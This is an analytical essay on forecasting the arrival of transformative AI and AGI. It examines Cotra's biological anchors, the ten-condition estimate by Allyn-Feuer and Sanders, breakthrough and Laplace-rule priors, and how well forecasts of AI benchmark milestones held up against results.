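| Anchor | Analogy | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, with a large allowance for less efficient learning | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with trials of about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
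| Genome | A network as fast as the others, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with trials of about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with trials of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
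| None of these | | More than any of the above | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or 10^24 in total. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because existing models needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. She still gave this anchor little weight, because companies could already afford much of the computation it implied and would presumably have built transformative AI if that were enough. She ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of values up to 10^27, which removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime estimate and raised its median to 10^28.

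She had a similar complaint about the genome anchor. It implied that the model for learning video games would cost only about $2 million, yet researchers had tried to build models with that kind of ability and failed.

For evolution, Cotra multiplied about 10^16 seconds by 10^25 FLOP a second, treating the average ancestor as a tiny worm in a population of 10^21. The result, about 10^41 FLOP, is close to the least computationally demanding of Shulman and Bostrom's simulations, which needs about 3 × 10^41 operations. It has the same selection-effect problem, since evolution might have needed many planets to produce intelligence once. Cotra nevertheless thought it about 90% likely that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough. AlphaStar plays StarCraft at a professional level, and its whole training run used less computation than the world's animals perform in a second. This is good evidence that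 engineers can beat evolution at a single skill, but weaker evidence about general intelligence.

The weights put 35% on anchors that require less compute than the medium horizon and 35% on possibilities that require more. The anchors' medians alone span 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Each anchor is also uncertain, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* puts the spread of the combined estimate at more than 20 orders of magnitude.

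### From a requirement to a date

Cotra then projected that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed at about the same rate. She expected developers to be spending around a billion dollars on a single training run by the mid-2020s, and more after that. For each year, the model gives the probability that somebody can afford the required computation. If every anchor underestimated that requirement, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

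The blogger Scott Alexander gave the results in *Biological Anchors* (2022): a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

The framework treats computation as a key bottleneck and uses it as a stand-in for everything else, as the research group Epoch AI explains, so these figures are not quite probabilities that transformative AI will exist. Cotra thought this would make the model too optimistic about the next few years, when developers might have enough chips but lack suitable data or testing, and too pessimistic about the 2070s, by which time somebody would probably have found another way to build it.

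In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, mainly because she had lowered the target. She put the probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had been picturing AI that could do almost anything a remote worker can, but had come to think that automating most AI research would change the world nearly as fast. Such AI might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so she also put more weight on short horizons.

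### What an error in the requirement costs

Effective compute counts a better algorithm as if it were extra chips, so a forecaster can multiply the gains from better hardware, bigger budgets and better algorithms into a single growth rate.

Genewein and colleagues estimate each factor from the trends of the past decade or longer:

- Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year.
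- Investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year.
- Algorithms need about a third as much computation each year for the same result.

The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. The first two factors give 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the computation developers actually used for the largest training runs. The third factor is the least certain because it depends on which result is measured, and Genewein and colleagues cite another estimate of about sixfold. Cotra's 2020 assumptions amounted to growth of only about 3.6-fold a year, according to Alexander's review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

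Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the requirement is a thousand times too low. The resulting delay is 3 divided by the logarithm (base 10) of the yearly growth:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Assumption | Delay from a thousandfold error |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5-fold | Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 2.2 years |
| 11.25-fold | Genewein and colleagues' figures | 2.9 years |
| 4.5-fold | As above, but investment stops growing | 4.6 years |
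| 3.6-fold | Cotra's assumptions in 2020 | 5.4 years |

A large error in the compute estimate shifts the forecast by only a few years if compute keeps growing quickly. Even the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors amount to about 12 years at 11.25-fold growth a year, or 23 years at 3.6-fold. This tolerance for error is the best argument for attempting such an estimate. But if investors lose patience or chip factories cannot keep up, the same error could shift the forecast by decades.

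### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the amount of computation in a brain does not constrain how much a different method needs, because the method would use computation differently. In his view, the computation a project needs depends on how much its designers understand. Designers who understand nothing can only copy evolution, which would take an absurd amount of computation, and nobody can calculate in advance how much each new insight will save. He added that the first AGI might not be the kind of system that Cotra's formula describes.

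Yudkowsky also pointed to the record of such forecasts. In 1988 Moravec had used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. Cotra's median was about thirty years away, which fit a half-joking rule, named after the writer Charles Platt, that AI forecasts are always about thirty years out. Yudkowsky suspected that a forecaster with so many inputs to choose can unknowingly choose ones that give a respectable date.

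The history of flight supports his main point. Bad data about wings delayed the Wrights, and no calculation about bird muscles would have shown when they would get better data.

Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method was still useful for setting a rough latest date. He reasoned that if training an enormous network would work, then by the time somebody can afford to do it, either they will have done it or somebody will have found a cheaper way. A new method can therefore only bring the date forward. Cotra had made the same argument in her report.

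This reply holds only if the compute-heavy route would work. Cotra thought it about 80% likely that the long-horizon approach, or one needing less compute, would work, while Yudkowsky expected networks like GPT-3 to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. The reply also weakens the forecast from a median of 2052 to "probably by the 2050s, and perhaps much sooner". Cotra herself recommended reading her dates as a rough central estimate, because she expected practical delays to offset the chance of a route needing less compute.

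Karnofsky also thought that Moravec had done rather well. Most people in 1988 would have said that human-level AI was nowhere in sight. Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 looks wrong by years rather than many decades, given that people in 2026 argue about whether existing systems count as AGI. His forecast is hard to count as a failure of the method, though one good guess doesn't validate it.

A result from 2022 gives Yudkowsky better support. Researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making their language models too large and training them on too little text. With a smaller model and more text, they could get better performance from the same computation. This should bring advanced AI closer, but in Cotra's model it pushed advanced AI further away. Her model sets the number of parameters by comparison with the brain, and the new result meant that a network of that size needed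 more data. That makes sense only if transformative AI needs a brain-like number of parameters, which Yudkowsky disputed.

### How the inputs turned out

In 2023 Tom Davidson published an extended version of Cotra's model, in which AI speeds up its own development. Two years later John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against newer data. Alexander applies the results to Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*:

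| Input | Yearly growth expected | Yearly growth according to later data |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in the largest training runs | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Both inputs were too low, and algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra's estimates of prices and budgets were close, so she largely foresaw the boom in data centres. She left out the length of training runs, which also grew.

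Cotra had warned readers about the weakest input, the rate of algorithmic progress. In a passage that Alexander quotes, she wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a study of six image-recognition programs published between 2012 and 2019. The last needed 44 times less computation than the first to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this rate to 1.3-fold because researchers had been able to work directly on that one test, which they could not do for transformative AI.

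Later research found that the measured rate of progress can vary tenfold depending on the task. Progress looks slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and the accuracy level used in the image study was easy to reach by 2019. Most of the error therefore came from the image study, and Cotra's adjustment added to it.

Errors in a growth rate compound, unlike errors in the requirement. Over ten years, the difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of more than 50,000. Starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, growth at the expected rate would have brought the largest training runs to the equivalent of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP by 2026. At the higher rate they reach about 1.5 × 10^29, which is past the lifetime anchor's median and within a factor of 100 of the short-horizon median. The medium-horizon median is nearly 15 years away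 from 2026 at the expected rate, and about five years away at the higher rate.

When Crox put newer growth rates into Davidson's model, the date for automating the whole economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also cut the compute requirement from 10^36 FLOP, which was in line with Cotra's report, to about 2 × 10^32, based on an estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already do. Alexander attributes the 2030 date for AGI to the new growth rates, which overstates their effect.

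These reviews mostly test the growth rates. Nobody can check the requirement until transformative AI exists, and the medium-horizon figure could still be wrong by many orders of magnitude in either direction. Alexander argues that AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours without being AGI, so a horizon of seconds cannot be enough. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a training trial, and the Dota program showed that a model can learn from short trials and still perform well over a longer period.

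Yudkowsky's criticism has a mixed record so far. Large neural networks kept improving after GPT-3, and nobody has needed to replace them with a different kind of system, although developers have added new ways of training and using them. But he was right that Cotra's forecast was too late. He had reasoned that either neural networks would succeed early or researchers would find something better before the 2050s, and the first seems to be happening.

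Two other critics came closer to the actual weakness. A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model depended on only one or two inputs, mainly the falling price of chips, and briefly mentioned that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who later headed the evaluation group Apollo Research, noted in 2022 that Cotra should have entered ranges, not single values, for key trends such as the price of computation. As a result, the model's overall uncertainty was too small. It gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the current median forecast, even though its estimates of the computation required spanned 20 orders of magnitude.

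In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) estimated some of the inputs to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when it used their estimates. When the organisers asked for the probability directly, the median superforecaster said 3.75%.

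## Counting the missing breakthroughs

Cotra's model turns every obstacle into an amount of computation. A forecaster can instead list what still has to happen before advanced AI arrives and estimate the chance of each item. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay contest on the probability of AGI by 2043, which its judges put at about 10% to 45%. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated 0.4%. Both nevertheless thought AGI was likely in the long run. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI.

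### Ten steps to 0.4%

Their target, "transformative AGI", is AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, for no more than $25 an hour. They named ten conditions for reaching it by 2043 and gave each a probability that assumes the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| 2. AI can learn jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
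| 3. One person's work costs under $25 an hour to compute | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| 6. Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| 7. AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning people to stop | 90% | 0.67% |
| 8. War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
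| 9. Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10. Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

They doubt the first condition partly because nobody could make a simulated worm crawl or eat after a decade of work, even though the real worm has 302 neurons and biologists have mapped all the connections between them.

The second condition is about time. People need twenty to thirty years to learn a skilled job, and much of that learning comes from seeing the result of one attempt before making the next. A faster computer does not shorten the wait for each result. An AI chef that improves a soufflé recipe after every attempt needs as long as a human chef to bake a hundred soufflés. Developers would have to replace such practice with simulations, recordings of people at work, or many copies of the AI that learn in parallel.

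The third condition lowers the total more than any other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure, partly because of research on how much computation it takes to imitate a single neuron. An AI that needed that much would have cost about $1 million an hour to run in 2023, roughly five orders of magnitude too much. They expected better hardware to cut the cost by at most two orders of magnitude, so the AI would have to run on about a thousandth of the brain's computation. They gave an 80% chance that the computation required is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. On a bell curve with that spread, the chance of needing a thousand times less than the brain is about 17%, close to their estimate of 16%.

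Using Cotra's figure for the brain in the same calculation raises the probability of the third condition to about 74%. The final answer rises only to 1.8%, because the calculation also multiplies by nine other factors.

However, the product is very sensitive to general optimism. Their ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%, meaning that ten steps at 58% each would give the same product, about 0.4%. Someone moderately more confident about every step, at 80% each, would get about 11%, which is more than twenty times as high. At 90% each, the product would be 35%.

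Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to try their own numbers and warn that even 10% is hard to reach. Deleting the first two conditions and all five possible derailments gives a probability of only 4.4%. One of their examples reaches 14% by doubling the probability of every technical condition, capped at 100%, and ruling out any deliberate slowdown.

### The multiple-stage objection

Yudkowsky calls this reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any event looks improbable if someone divides it into enough stages and gives each a moderate probability. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who has survived five stages has turned out stronger than expected, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves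 cite this case as an example of what to avoid.

Critics doubted that they had avoided it. Better AI would help with nearly all the technical conditions, since it could design robots, make AI cheaper to run and give investors a reason to build chip factories. If the first five conditions were so closely linked that they all held or all failed together, their joint probability would be that of the least likely one, 16% instead of 1.1%. The final answer would then be about 6%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recommend this adjustment to readers who believe in such a link. They also say that they had already allowed for some of the link, and that their 46% for chips and power would have been substantially lower if they hadn't assumed that the earlier steps succeed.

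Another objection is that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A very efficient algorithm needs few chips, and a clever enough AI can work with clumsy robots. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each one to be above average. If each has a 50% chance, all five are above average only 3% of the time, but their sum is above average half the time.

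The list also includes five events that could delay AGI but none that could speed it up, such as a race between governments, an investment boom, or an expensive early AGI that makes key discoveries. A critic gave each of these three a 5% chance of putting AGI back on schedule. The probability that at least one happens is 14%, so the final answer rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it rises to about 3%. One author replied that including such events was very reasonable and would produce much higher numbers.

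Some of the conditional probabilities also look too low. The 30% risk from war comes largely from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. But this estimate is conditional on chip production having already grown massively, and much of the new production would probably be outside Taiwan. One author accepted this criticism too.

In their defence, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their steps are generic and do not assume a particular kind of algorithm. They also used the same method to estimate the chance of transformative AGI by 2100. Because this allowed more time, they dropped the condition about fast learning, raised the probability of the third condition to 75%, and raised all the others. The product was 41%, which is a good answer to the objection that multiplying probabilities always gives a tiny result. It does not show that the 2043 figures are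 right, and the missing accelerators are a serious gap.

Even if the estimate is correct, it is weak evidence about superintelligence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explicitly exclude an AGI that is as intelligent as people but too expensive to replace most of them. They also point out that an AI able to destroy humanity in a single exceptional act would not have to be cheap. Such a system might not need robots in every workplace either. Keeping only the first condition and the five derailments gives 23%, which better reflects how likely they think some form of AGI is by 2043.

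### The ten conditions in late 2026

Three years later, the cost of computation looked like much less of an obstacle. If the cost of AI work falls fourfold a year, a rate Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, work that cost $1 million an hour in 2023 would cost $25 an hour by about 2031. But that rate comes from tasks AI can already do, and may not hold for a system nobody has built.

Chip production had also grown quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which is more than tenfold in two years. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that Google's parent company planned to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other projects. The number of chips needed depends on the third condition. Allyn-Feuer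 and Sanders thought that 100,000 silicon wafers would be easy to supply and a billion nearly impossible.

They had also argued that early AI would not speed up technology dramatically, since steam engines, electricity and computer chips all took decades to have their full effect. But in November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited the faster development of its models partly to AI systems that help build their successors. Executives have an interest in making such statements, and he did not say how large the effect is. Still, the ten conditions leave out this kind of acceleration.

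Robots had made less progress. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, said that AI was still "way off" human physical skill.

None of the five derailments had stopped the growth in computing by late 2026, and less time remained for one to do so. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 38% chance of avoiding all five over about twenty years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of avoiding them is about 46% over the remaining sixteen years, or 82% if AI needs only four more. They themselves advised readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to lower their estimates of the derailment risks substantially.

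### What researchers think is missing

The first condition, inventing the algorithms, is the hardest to assess because nobody has a complete list of what is missing. In January 2026 Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI. He thought they would concern:

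- **Continual learning.** Developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it. It can look up a fact for a user, but the underlying model does not change.
- **Memory.** A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. Hassabis wants models to keep what is important and discard the rest, as the brain does.
- **Long-term reasoning and planning.** People may study for four years to get a better job in ten, but AI systems could make plans only over short periods.

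He named more problems than breakthroughs, so he may expect one breakthrough to solve several of them. He also didn't rule out that scaling up existing methods would be enough, though he leaned against it. By his standard, AGI must have every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity. In January he thought AGI was five to ten years away.

He became more optimistic over the year. By May he expected AGI around 2030, and in October he put it two to three years away, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he says in Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Yet in April he still named continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved. He also admitted, according to Tom's Guide, that he meant some of his urgent language to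 make governments and economists take AGI more seriously, which is a reason for some caution about his dates.

A forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, argues that his list of missing abilities is hard to reconcile with such short timelines, especially as he seems unsure that the list is complete. It suggests asking people to forecast each ability separately, including continual learning, planning and generating creative ideas. This would make the disagreement more precise, but anyone who multiplied the forecasts together would run into the same problem as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, because one advance might deliver several of the abilities.

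Others think large language models are the wrong starting point. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* summarises two such positions. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) but will not be language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Hassabis, by contrast, is sure large models will be a key component of AGI, and doubts only whether they will be the whole of it.

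Continual learning is where this disagreement is most concrete. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes as believing that nobody can turn the later stages of a language model's training into real continual learning. If Byrnes is right, developers will need a different design. The reader is not sure of Byrnes's reasons but agrees that today's language models lack the design that continual learning needs. The reader also says that building it into the largest models would make little sense while companies train a new one every couple of months. Another comment suggests that the obstacle is more practical and economic than technical. These readers' comments don't settle whether continual learning requires a new kind of AI or is something that companies have had little reason to develop.

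Alexander takes the possibility of a hidden defect seriously, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026) that existing AI may be "fundamentally unsuitable" for many jobs in a way that its other weaknesses currently hide. He puts the chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge work at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will surpass the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of reaching that level.

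Superintelligence may require more than AGI does, namely the ability to form important new concepts. Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* describes a thought experiment by Genewein and colleagues in which an AI learns everything that people knew about physics before Newton. They think the AI would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concepts of universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Today's models get their concepts from human writing, and it is unclear whether a machine can form new ones that are equally important. Proving an open theorem is impressive but does not settle this, since people had already supplied the concepts used to state the theorem.

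### A simple model of breakthroughs

Suppose that AGI needs *k* more breakthroughs and that they arrive at random, but at a steady average rate. If the average number in a given period is *m*, the probability of exactly *j* breakthroughs in that period is

*e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*j* / *j*!

At one breakthrough every two years, *m* is 1 for a two-year period. There is a 37% chance of no breakthrough in that time and a 37% chance of exactly one, which leaves 26% for two or more. The same calculation gives the chance of finishing for other values of *k* and longer periods:

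| Breakthroughs needed (*k*) | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 92% | 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 71% | 96% |
| 3 | 8% | 46% | 88% |
| 4 | 2% | 24% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 11% | 56% |
| Equal bet on 2 and 5 | 13% | 41% | 76% |

The last row is for a forecaster who thinks *k* is equally likely to be 2 or 5. The chance of finishing within two years is halfway between 26% and 0.4%, or about 13%. Rounding the average *k* of 3.5 down to 3 would give 8%, and rounding it up to 4 would give 2%. Averaging *k* first makes early arrival look much less likely than it is, because nearly all of the 13% comes from the possibility that only two breakthroughs are missing.

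Over ten years the effect reverses. The uncertain forecaster gives 76%, slightly less than the midpoint between the results for 3 and 4 breakthroughs, because five may still be needed. Uncertainty about *k* therefore puts more probability both soon and far in the future, as in the real forecasts from Kokotajlo and Erdil.

We can also use the model to check whether Hassabis's views are consistent. If one or two breakthroughs are missing and one arrives every two years on average, the average wait is two or four years, which roughly matches his October forecast. The forum post's complaint is therefore about the assumed rate of breakthroughs.

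Past discoveries suggest a slower rate of breakthroughs. Astral Codex Ten lists four landmarks since 2010: modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design behind language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step before answering in 2024. The average gap is 4.7 years. At that rate, one breakthrough would take about five years on average and two would take about nine, which is close to what Hassabis said in January. The chance of making two within two years falls from 26% at the faster rate to 7%.

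Four landmarks are too few to establish a rate, and Alexander chose them with hindsight. The gaps have also been getting shorter, and far more people now work on AI than in 2010. But a new idea may need years of engineering before it is useful. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander expects the next delay to be shorter because most of that time went into scaling up, and companies now have the computers.

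The model crudely treats breakthroughs as separate and equally hard, although one discovery might provide both memory and continual learning, and another might remain out of reach for decades. People who think that nobody can predict breakthroughs will reject any figure for the rate, but then they cannot be confident that the rate is low.

### Seventy years without success

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, makes a forecast without listing any missing ideas. A prior is the probability someone gives to an event before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson's priors are "semi-informative" because they use little more than how long people have been trying to build AGI without success and a rough idea of how often such projects succeed.

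Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* introduces a model that treats the development of AGI as a series of trials, as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains. Each trial, such as a year of research, has the same unknown chance of success, and every failure is evidence that this chance is low. The report counts a system as AGI only if it costs no more than a person who does the same tasks, and it dates the start of the field to a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College.

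The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It has three steps:

1. Before the first trial, treat every possible chance of success *p*, from 0 to 1, as equally likely.
2. After *n* failures, weight each value of *p* by (1 − *p*)^*n*, the probability that it would have produced those failures.
3. The weighted average of *p* is then 1/(*n* + 2), which is the chance that the next trial succeeds.

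Researchers failed to build AGI in the 70 years from 1956 to 2026, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%. The chance over the next *t* years is *t*/(*n* + 1 + *t*), where *n* is the number of years of failure. This gives about 12% for ten years.

Laplace's rule starts oddly high. It gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, so someone using it in 1956 would have thought AGI by 1957 as likely as not. Davidson's approach allows a lower starting chance. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, for example, then after 70 years of failure it is 1 in 370 for the next year and less than 3% over the next ten years. Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

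The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Davidson also considered counting researcher-years, or the computation that developers use, instead of calendar years. Suppose research is growing so fast that the next five years will contain as much of it as all the years since 1956. If each researcher-year is a trial, the number of trials will double, and Laplace's rule gives about a 50% chance of success in those five years, compared with 7% if each calendar year is a trial.

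Alexander's essay applies nearly the same formula to breakthroughs and calls it Lindy's Law. If something has not happened for *a* years, the chance that it happens in the next *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important idea within three years is 3/12, or 25%. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, so an idea of that importance has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. Alexander concludes that people who think AGI needs a new kind of AI should still take early dates seriously. That conclusion is reasonable, although an equally important idea may not be the one that AGI needs.

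These rules don't take into account anything researchers have learned. Laplace's rule gives 1.4% for the next year whether the AI systems of 2026 can barely play chess or can do almost every job. Counting from Bhabha's forecast in 1955, it also gives 1.4% for a fusion power plant, although the two fields face very different obstacles. At the end of 1938, a physicist using the rule and counting from 1903, when Curie and Laborde measured the heat of radium, would have put the chance of a controlled release of atomic energy in the following year at slightly under 3%. Hahn and Strassmann's identification of barium that December would not have changed the estimate.

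## Forecasts of AI milestones checked against results

Forecasters who follow AI closely can use knowledge that Laplace's rule leaves out. Enough of their predictions can now be checked against results to show how well they judge the difficulty of the next milestone.

### Early optimism

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, August 1955) set out a plan for ten men to spend two months on making machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could solve, and improve themselves. The four researchers expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems if the right group worked on it together for a summer.

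*Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* lists a 1957 forecast by Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth organisers, said in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

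We can test AI forecasts more fairly by fixing the questions in advance and scoring every answer than by listing famous mistakes, because whoever compiles such a list chooses predictions that were wrong. The list is therefore poor evidence for some people's view that AI has a history of hype and that we should discount new forecasts accordingly. Muehlhauser (2016) examined this view for Open Philanthropy.

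### The MATH test

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up such a test with his research group in August 2021. They asked professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The deadlines were 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. Forecasters gave whole probability distributions, so the organisers could also check whether they were too sure of themselves. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results:

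| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images that someone has altered to cause errors | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

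The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% as early as 2025. AI passed 50% in 2022. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

The timing exaggerates the error. The 50.3% result was published on the day the forecasts fell due and raised the record from about 7% in a single jump. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters' more serious mistake was giving almost no probability to a jump that large. Hypermind's software limited how widely its forecasters could spread their estimates, but Samotsvety had no such limit and its forecast was also too low.

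Forecasts for the following year were better. Steinhardt published his in July 2022. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH record reached 69.6% by June 2023, slightly below his median forecast, and that the MMLU record was moderately above his median. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt had named most sources of improvement in advance, though he forgot that bigger models would also train on more data. People can therefore learn to forecast a benchmark a year ahead, at least once they have seen how fast scores can rise.

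### Superforecasters and the Mathematical Olympiad

The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters estimated inputs to Cotra's model also asked about AI milestones. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions that have answers so far. These are the probabilities that the two groups gave to what actually happened in AI:

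| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, although none solved the hardest problem. A year later, several systems earned perfect scores, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

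One wrong forecast on an event given a 2.3% chance does not discredit a forecaster. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor forecasting, but they had a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

Superforecasters often do well by assuming that the world will change slowly. In this tournament, individual participants failed to beat a rule that predicts no change, or one that extends the current trend. Even the median of all participants did not beat trend extrapolation. Participants were pessimistic about some technologies but much too hopeful about cheap green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

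Forecast dates for general AI moved in the same direction as the benchmark results. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that the Metaculus crowd expected the first truly general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. A median date should normally move a little later with each year that passes without the event, because forecasters can rule that year out. This one moved 16 years earlier in two years. If the crowd could have foreseen these revisions, it should have made them at once. Two revisions are too few to tell whether the crowd was slow to learn or was reacting properly to news nobody could have expected.

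### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored in October 2026

Forecasters kept underestimating AI after these surprises. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own, with what happened. In August 2025 Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to collect regular forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

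Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year earlier. The median expert surveyed in November or December 2025 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected even less, 14% on the test's hard problems in 2026.

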